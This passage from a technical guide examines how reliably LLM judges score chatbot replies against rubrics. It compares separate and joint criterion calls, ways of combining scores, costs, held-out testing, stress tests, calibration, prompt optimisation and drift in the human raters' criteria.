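| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 criteria | 0 criteria | 2 criteria |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call hurt GPT-4o most on the content of essays for one assignment, where tau fell from 0.652 to 0.610. On the two assignments that asked students to write about a text they had read, scoring all the criteria in one call worked better than separate calls for the criteria listed first (content and keeping to the assignment) and worse for those listed later (language and narrative quality). This may be because seeing the other criteria helps a judge identify what "content" excludes, while earlier scores distort only the later ones. The persuasive essays don't fit this explanation, because there the joint call did better only on the last criterion, spelling and grammar conventions.

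Huynh and colleagues noticed that agreement in the joint call on those two assignments dropped at the third criterion, language, and suggested that this might reflect an order effect. Order can explain only part of the drop, because GPT-4o's agreement also fell when each criterion had its own call. From content to language, it fell by 0.046 and 0.086 in separate calls, compared with 0.101 and 0.142 in the joint call. Language must therefore be harder for GPT-4o to judge the way people do.

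GPT-4o's agreement rose on all 13 criteria when the separate calls also included three scored essays and some background on the grading. On word choice, for example, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama 3.1 70B got significantly worse on three of the five criteria for persuasive essays. The examples and the background were always added together, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

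The essay prompts that asked for an overall score originally had 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three significantly lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two assignments (from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687) and raised it on the third (from 0.629 to 0.644). Only the examples for the two assignments where agreement fell came with explanations of the scores, and losing those explanations may have lowered agreement more than losing the essays did.

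### Newer judges gain less from separate calls

The largest recent comparison found hardly any general advantage to rating criteria separately or together. For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-rated texts in September 2026. Each model rated the criteria once in separate calls and once in a single call. This gave 27 differences in accuracy, one for each model on each set, of which 13 favoured the single call, 11 favoured separate calls and three were exactly zero.

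Four of the differences had 95% intervals that excluded zero. On essays by learners of English, the single call raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Only the two essay gains remained significant after the main correction for running 27 tests. Without the essays, the pooled differences were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all of which were compatible with zero.

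The essay gains from the single call may come partly from Luna scoring less severely. Its essay scores averaged 1.28 levels below people's in separate calls and 1.05 below in the single call. This moved more syntax scores onto the right level, raising accuracy for syntax from 13.2% to 30.6%. Despite the average gain, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion, the criterion on which Luna had done best in separate calls.

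The two methods can have similar averages and still give different verdicts on individual ratings. Luna's verdicts differed between the methods on 24.3% of the ratings. Some of this is noise, since resending an identical single-call prompt changed 13.8% of its verdicts on a smaller sample. On that sample, changing the method changed more verdicts than resending the prompt did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the difference.

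These judges reason before they answer, which may help them keep the criteria separate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which gained so much on instruction following, are older and don't reason by default. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini also reasons but did worse with a joint prompt on Multi-Crit's reasoning questions.

A production study from September 2026 gives stronger evidence for the joint call. Its judge's kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the judge graded all the criteria in one call and added an overall verdict. Both changes together produced that gain, and the overall verdict may have contributed a good deal, since combining criterion scores in software easily introduces errors.

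### Combining the scores again

A team choosing between two chatbots eventually needs one overall score for each. Suppose the gym rates relevance, politeness and grammar, and customers care mostly about relevance. They prefer Reply A, which explains how to cancel but is rude and has a typo, to Reply B, a friendly, well-written paragraph about membership plans.

| Scores | Reply A: relevance, politeness, grammar | Reply B: relevance, politeness, grammar | Average of A | Average of B |
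|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, all correct | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Joint call with a halo effect | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Averaging the scores from the separate calls picks the wrong reply, even though all six scores are correct. The joint call gets four of the six wrong but still picks the right reply, because relevance influenced the other scores and so counted for more than a third of the average. Scoring the criteria separately removed that accidental weighting, and the developers did not replace it. With a weight of 0.8 for relevance and 0.1 for each of the other two criteria, the correct scores give A 2.7 and B 1.4.

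The loss can be large even if a judge rates every criterion perfectly. Suppose people's overall verdict is a weighted sum of $k$ criteria with weights $w_i$, and the criteria are uncorrelated and vary equally. A plain average of the criterion scores then correlates with the overall verdict at

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt{k \sum_i w_i^2}}$$

If four uncorrelated criteria have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their plain average has a correlation of 0.69 with the weighted total. A judge that gives one overall score with a correlation of 0.75 would do better, even if it could not rate any single criterion well. The plain average improves when the criteria are correlated with each other, reaching 0.91 if every pair correlates at 0.5.

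The rubric study has the data for a fair comparison, because it also measured how well combined criterion scores matched people's overall scores. All the figures in this table use the same human scores and no added examples beyond those in the original essay prompts:

| Judge and task | Judge's overall score | Criteria in separate calls, combined | Criteria in one call, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
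| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o, persuasive essays | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o, text-based essays, general rubric | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o, text-based essays, specific rubric | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, persuasive essays | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, text-based essays, general rubric | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
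| Llama 3.1 70B, text-based essays, specific rubric | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.592 |

Asking for an overall score worked best in seven of the eight rows. On instructions, separate calls recovered much of what the joint call had lost but still fell short of the single question. (The essay prompts for overall scores did contain examples, while these criterion prompts had none, which gives the overall scores some advantage on essays.)

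How the researchers combined the scores probably explains part of the shortfall. For instructions, they used the share of questions answered "yes", which gives a trivial formatting requirement the same weight as the main request. For essays, they used Pareto dominance, where one essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but it is very strict. GPT-4o's scores are probability-weighted, so exact ties are rare, and an essay that is a full point ahead on four criteria but 0.01 behind on the fifth doesn't win.

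Huynh and colleagues chose this conservative rule because the two sets of human ratings covered slightly different qualities. The people who gave persuasive essays an overall score were told to ignore spelling and grammar, but the criterion scores included them. Even the human overall and criterion scores for those essays agreed at only 0.591 under this rule. GPT-4o's 0.279 is therefore specific to this combination of criteria and rule, and better weights would probably raise it.

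Dividing a quality into criteria can also change how severe a judge is. In Sunkavalli's audit, eleven judges gave some of the Brazilian essays a single score out of 1,000 as well as scores on the five criteria. Changing the rubric this way shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A cutoff chosen for overall scores therefore needs to be rechecked before it is used on totals built from criteria.

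If the gym wants both a ranking and a diagnosis, it can ask for the overall verdict in a separate call and use the criterion scores only to find out what went wrong. It could also count politeness only when a reply is relevant. Either choice is easier to defend than averaging the scores equally by default.

### What the extra calls cost

Rating $k$ criteria separately takes $k$ times as many calls, but usually costs less than $k$ times as much. Let the general instructions have $a$ tokens, the conversation $n$, each criterion $c$ and the judge's output for each criterion $o$, and let an output token cost $g$ times as much as an input token. In units of one input token, the costs are

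$$\text{joint} = a + n + kc + gko, \qquad \text{separate} = k(a + n + c) + gko$$

The output term is the same in both, so separate calls use more tokens only because they send the instructions and the conversation $k$ times instead of once.

For the gym, suppose there are four criteria of 50 tokens each, 150 tokens of instructions and a conversation of 1,200 tokens, with output tokens costing five times as much as input tokens:

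| Setting | Joint call | Four separate calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare scores, 10 output tokens per criterion | 1,750 | 5,800 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning first, 300 output tokens per criterion | 7,550 | 11,600 | 1.5 |
| Bare scores, with caching | 1,750 | 2,155 | 1.2 |

With caching, the provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. The last row assumes that stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

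Rao and Callison-Burch's actual bills show that rating each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna and 1.79 times as much for Gemini. They attribute this mainly to the judges using output tokens on every criterion whether the criteria were rated separately or together. The increase also depends on how many criteria a text has. Across the nine sets of texts, separate calls multiplied the number of requests by between 2 and 10, and Luna's cost by between 1.35 and 2.33.

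Those prompts put the criterion before the text to be rated, so the requests for one text shared little beyond their opening instructions, and Luna paid the full price for nearly every copy of the text. The gym can avoid this by putting the conversation before the criterion. The four calls can also run at the same time, so the developers don't have to wait four times as long. If one reply is malformed, they lose only one score instead of all four.

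## How to test and strengthen a rating prompt for new data

After adding examples or splitting a joint template, a developer still needs to check whether the prompt works on a new chatbot. Testing on held-out replies from the chatbots used for tuning doesn't show this, so the developer also has to hold out all the replies from some chatbots.

### A test that holds out whole chatbots

The gym could run the test like this:

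1. Collect about 100 replies from every chatbot the judge has to rate. Take equal numbers, because a sample in proportion to traffic may contain only a handful of replies from a new chatbot.
2. Have two people rate every reply separately, without seeing the judge's scores, and then settle their disagreements. Keep the original ratings to measure how well the two people agree.
3. Set one chatbot aside completely. Split the other chatbots' replies into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all the turns of a conversation together.
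4. Write and reword the prompt on the tuning set only. Then freeze it, along with the judge model, the parser and the settings.
5. Send each test reply to the judge four times, twice under the frozen prompt and twice under a rewording that a colleague has checked for identical meaning. Do the same with the replies from the chatbot set aside.
6. For each chatbot, report the share of readable replies (before any fallback scores), repeat agreement, rewording agreement and the correlation with people, all with intervals. If anything depends on a cutoff, also report how far the judge's average is from people's.

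If the prompt does well on new replies from familiar chatbots but badly on the chatbot set aside, the developers have probably fitted it to the familiar ones. If they then use the set-aside chatbot's replies to repair the prompt, they need another unseen chatbot for the next test. If they have only a few chatbots, they can repeat the whole procedure, setting a different one aside each time.

The intervals matter even when no failures appear, since 100 readable replies out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. They account only for uncertainty from which replies were sampled, so results from three chatbots are weak evidence about a fourth, however many replies each one supplied.

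### Pooled figures that pass

Suppose the gym requires 95% readable replies, 95% repeat agreement, 90% rewording agreement and a correlation of at least 0.6. It tests a frozen prompt on 100 replies from each of three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Readable | Repeat agreement | Rewording agreement | Correlation with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 99% | 97% | 92% | 0.70 (0.58 to 0.79) |
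| Phone app | 98% | 96% | 91% | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |
| New chatbot | 96% | 98% | 93% | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.29) |
| All together | 98% | 97% | 92% | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.75) |

The pooled figures pass every requirement, but on the new chatbot the judge is hardly better than guessing. As in the 2023 competition, the pooled correlation mostly reflects agreement about which chatbot is best. Here judge and people both give the three chatbots average scores of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and scores within each chatbot have a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled correlation adds the covariance within chatbots to the covariance between their averages:

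$$r = \frac{0.121 + 0.167}{0.250 + 0.167} = 0.69$$

Real validation data can hide a failure in the same way. In *FindLink* (2026), the judge's average scores for 12 systems correlated with people's at 0.958, yet people gave one of those systems, Hunyuan-7B, 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it 2.25. Judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed with people on whether answers were correct with an overall kappa of about 0.8, but kappa was 0.65 for riddles in Swahili and 0.98 for those in Catalan. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a case where system rankings matched people's perfectly, but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric.

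### Stress tests on altered replies

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from RAND that automates tests in which the responses change and the rating prompt stays the same. A language model paraphrases the responses, lengthens or shortens them, changes their spacing, or rewrites them so that the correct verdict flips. For rating scales, it can also write new responses aimed at each score. A second model checks the results, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. The judge passes an item when its score matches the expected one.

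The table gives average pass rates for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, while the other two benchmarks ask for a yes-or-no verdict on safety:

| Change to the response | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing only, three versions | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
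| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to flip the verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The top row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes hurt judges more than paraphrases do. On the essays, judges did about as badly on exact copies as on copies with altered spacing, so the spacing may not have caused the failures. On FORTRESS, paraphrases hurt judges much more than spacing changes did. Most tests also had only about ten items per judge.

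The harness is still useful before switching chatbots, because a new chatbot will probably format its replies differently or write at a different length. The harness doesn't measure rewording agreement, since the rating prompt never changes. It also tests only the faults that someone thought to generate. The gym would have to add the restated requests itself.

### Finding the verdicts most likely to be wrong

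Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use prompt changes to estimate how far to trust a single verdict, without human labels. Several judges choose between two answers, and the majority decides. The method then computes three warning signs for the item:

- Uncertainty: the panel's combined probabilities are close to an even split.
- Mismatch: individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict.
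- Sensitivity: the probabilities move when the two answers trade places or when the rubric becomes stricter or asks for evidence first.

Software converts each sign into a percentile $z$ among unlabelled reference items and combines them:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1 - z_{\text{uncertainty}})(1 - z_{\text{mismatch}})(1 - z_{\text{sensitivity}})\right]^{1/3}$$

On one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the judges voted unanimously for the wrong answer, so a check that only counted votes would have missed the error. Uncertainty (0.652) and mismatch (0.482) were ordinary, but sensitivity was higher than on nearly every reference item, and the risk score was 0.967.

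The average improvement is modest. On Chatbot Arena, 34.3% of the majority verdicts were wrong. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, 19.5% were wrong, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler methods. A team could use the score to decide which verdicts a person should check, but about one in five of the verdicts accepted without a check would still be wrong.

The score ranks verdicts within a set and doesn't estimate an error rate. If a new chatbot made every verdict less reliable, and the reference items came from that chatbot too, half of the verdicts would still look safer than average. Ba and colleagues drew reference and test items from the same benchmark, so they did not test the score on a new source. They also warn that the method can miss errors the judges share. It needs several judges whose token probabilities are available.

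### Screening judges without human ratings

Human experts are expensive, so it makes sense to drop bad LLM judges before asking for experts' time. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They first checked the raw scores of five judges. Then they compared the three local judges with the two commercial ones, looked for judges that favoured their own model family, and tested whether the choice of coach depended on the judge. They have not carried out the last stage of their procedure, which is to compare the judges with experts.

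Checking the raw scores showed that 671 of Qwen3.8-27B's 8,400 scores were outside the five permitted values and that Gemma-4-31B had left out 137 scores. It also showed that GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of six test conditions, so those scores could not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Developers can roughly check a rating prompt's validity by planting broken responses in the data, since recognizing them as bad takes no expertise. Thirty-five of the coach's responses served as such a test by accident. They had hit the length limit, nearly all after trailing off into repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges scored them 0.37 to 0.55 lower on relevance than the other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Granite-4.2-30B scored them almost the same (0.979 against 0.992).

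The comparison between judges is weaker evidence. DeShong and colleagues kept a local judge on a criterion unless its agreement with the commercial judges was significantly lower than their agreement with each other. That standard was low because the two commercial judges' rankings correlated at only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 for correctness. A smaller sample would also make the test easier to pass, because its wider intervals are more likely to include zero.

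Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten open-model judges with an error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the shared mistakes, because agreement among judges cannot reveal them.

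### Averaging and task-specific criteria

Averaging removes only some kinds of error. Suppose a judge's error on a reply has three independent parts: a mistake it makes under any wording (variance $\sigma_b^2$), an effect of the particular wording ($\sigma_w^2$) and random variation between calls ($\sigma_e^2$). With $m$ wordings and $k$ samples under each, the average score has an error variance of

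$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mk}$$

If the three variances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, one call has an error variance of 0.70. Eight samples under one wording reduce it to 0.35, and one sample under each of eight wordings reduces it to 0.26. No number of calls can reduce it below 0.20. The gym's judge counts a restated request as an answer under every wording, so averaging would not remove that error.

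*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* measures the gain from averaging on RewardBench 2. The judge scores four responses from 1 to 10 and is right only if the correct response gets the highest score with no tie. Some prompts also had a one-sentence criterion for the type of task, such as checking that the steps in a maths answer were valid:

| Method | Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
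|---|---|---|---|
| One score | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of eight, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Average of eight, with criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |

For GPT-5.4, the two techniques together added 11.9 percentage points at 5.3 times the cost, and three samples gave most of the benefit of averaging. The small Haiku model did better for a quarter of the price. Adding a scored reference example to the eight-sample average made no real difference (81.7%), but the judge model had supplied the score itself, as in the many-shot experiment by Song and colleagues.

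Averaging improves accuracy partly by breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. Under the extreme assumption that the correct response is always one of two tied for first place, choosing between them at random would raise accuracy to about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. The gym rates one reply at a time and has no ties to break, so averaging should help it less.

With eight samples, the criteria raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy from 82.7% to 83.4% but lowered its accuracy on maths from 89.0% to 75.3%. It is unclear why an instruction to check the reasoning would lower accuracy on maths. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have adopted the criteria.

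Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found an even larger reversal in prompts for ordinary tasks. Adding generic rules raised Qwen 2.5 7B's passes on a data-extraction test from 4 of 30 to 22 of 30, but cut its passes on answering from cited sources from 26 to 9. These were not rating prompts, and the model is small, but rerunning every test after every edit is an easy safeguard for a judge too.

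### Calibration to people's scores

Calibration corrects the judge's scores afterwards, without changing the prompt. The simplest version uses items that people have rated to fit a line, $a + bs$, that predicts the human score from the judge's score $s$. This can correct the judge's average and its use of the scale, but it leaves the correlation with human scores unchanged if $b$ is positive. A correction fitted to one source of data also may not work on another. If the judge overrates the old chatbot by 0.3 points and the new one by 0.9, subtracting 0.3 still leaves the new chatbot's scores 0.6 points too high.

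Calibration can help more when there are several criterion scores, because it can learn how much weight to give each one. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of ten single-criterion judges. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variation in overall scores, a simple linear fit 54.4% and a small neural network 57.8%. The overall scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, from a child to a chief executive, so real people's preferences may be harder to predict. The training and test items also came from the same dataset, so the gains may not carry over to new data.

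### Automatic prompt optimisation

Software called a prompt optimiser can also do the rewording. It proposes instructions or sets of examples, tries them on labelled items and keeps the ones that work best.

Jang and Silavong (2025), in *InstaJudge*, tested several optimisers on four datasets from J.P. Morgan Chase, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their own method draws sets of human-labelled examples with roughly the same mix of labels as the data, then keeps the set on which the judge agrees least with people when given no examples. Combined with optimised instructions, this raised agreement with people by an average of 64%.

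Two of the 22 comparisons raise that average a lot because agreement started near zero, rising from 0.045 to 0.261 in one and from 0.093 to 0.328 in the other. Without them, the average gain is about 34%, which is still worthwhile for a method that usually needs only 20 to 50 labels. But Jang and Silavong trained and tested on different items from the same dataset, so they didn't measure the gain on data from a new source.

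*PromptOps* comes closer to a test on new data. Its judges rated 500 turns of online-shopping conversations in sequence, and optimisers revised the prompt at intervals using people's scores for the turns so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad turns. The table shows how much lower the judge's average error was than with the original prompt, in one of the three kinds of sequence they tried:

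| Judge and what the optimiser changed | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, scoring rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, instructions and then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

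After the change, the rewritten rubric lost its large advantage and did worse than the prompt it replaced. Its average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Part of the reversal arose because the original prompt's error evidently fell at the same time. The researchers think the rubric had become specialised to the earlier turns, though they did not establish this. Choosing examples gave Gemma 4 a smaller but much steadier advantage. With GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller search for examples improved results by only about 10% even before the change.

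Running the optimiser to revise the prompt as soon as the average error on 20 recent turns reached 0.4, rather than on a fixed schedule, lowered the rubric method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. This relied on human scores for every turn, which few developers would have. All the turns came from one benchmark, and only the mix of scores changed. Neither study tuned a prompt on some chatbots and then tested it on a chatbot not used in the tuning.

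### When people change the standard

The human ratings in all these tests can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several candidate graders for each, asks the user to mark outputs good or bad, and then picks the graders that best match those marks.

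The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. This happened even when they had graded a few outputs before writing any criteria, because later outputs raised questions that earlier ones had not. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that nobody can fix the criteria completely before reading the outputs.

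Detailed guidelines don't remove the problem. The annotators in *CulturalRiddles* mostly agreed on how many points an answer deserved, but they agreed less on which of 13 kinds of error it contained (kappa = 0.41). The researchers mainly blame guidelines that left room for interpretation, for example about when a wrong guess was in the right category.

Criteria drift complicates a test that depends on a frozen prompt and unseen replies. Suppose the gym's raters start rating the new chatbot's replies and decide that a link to the cancellation page counts as a full answer. The old ratings may then follow a different rule from the new ones, and the judge will seem to fail on one of the chatbots. If the developers add the new rule to the prompt, they have used the test replies to write the prompt, so those replies are no longer unseen.

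The gym can avoid most of this with a practice round. Before step 2, the raters grade a few replies from every chatbot, including the one to be set aside, and discuss the criteria until they stop changing them. They then discard those replies and rate fresh ones. Someone other than the prompt's author should do this, so that the author doesn't see the new chatbot's replies. If the criteria change again later, the raters can re-rate 30 or so old replies, mixed in with new ones and with the old ratings hidden. If many ratings change, the developers need to re-rate the old set before they blame the judge.
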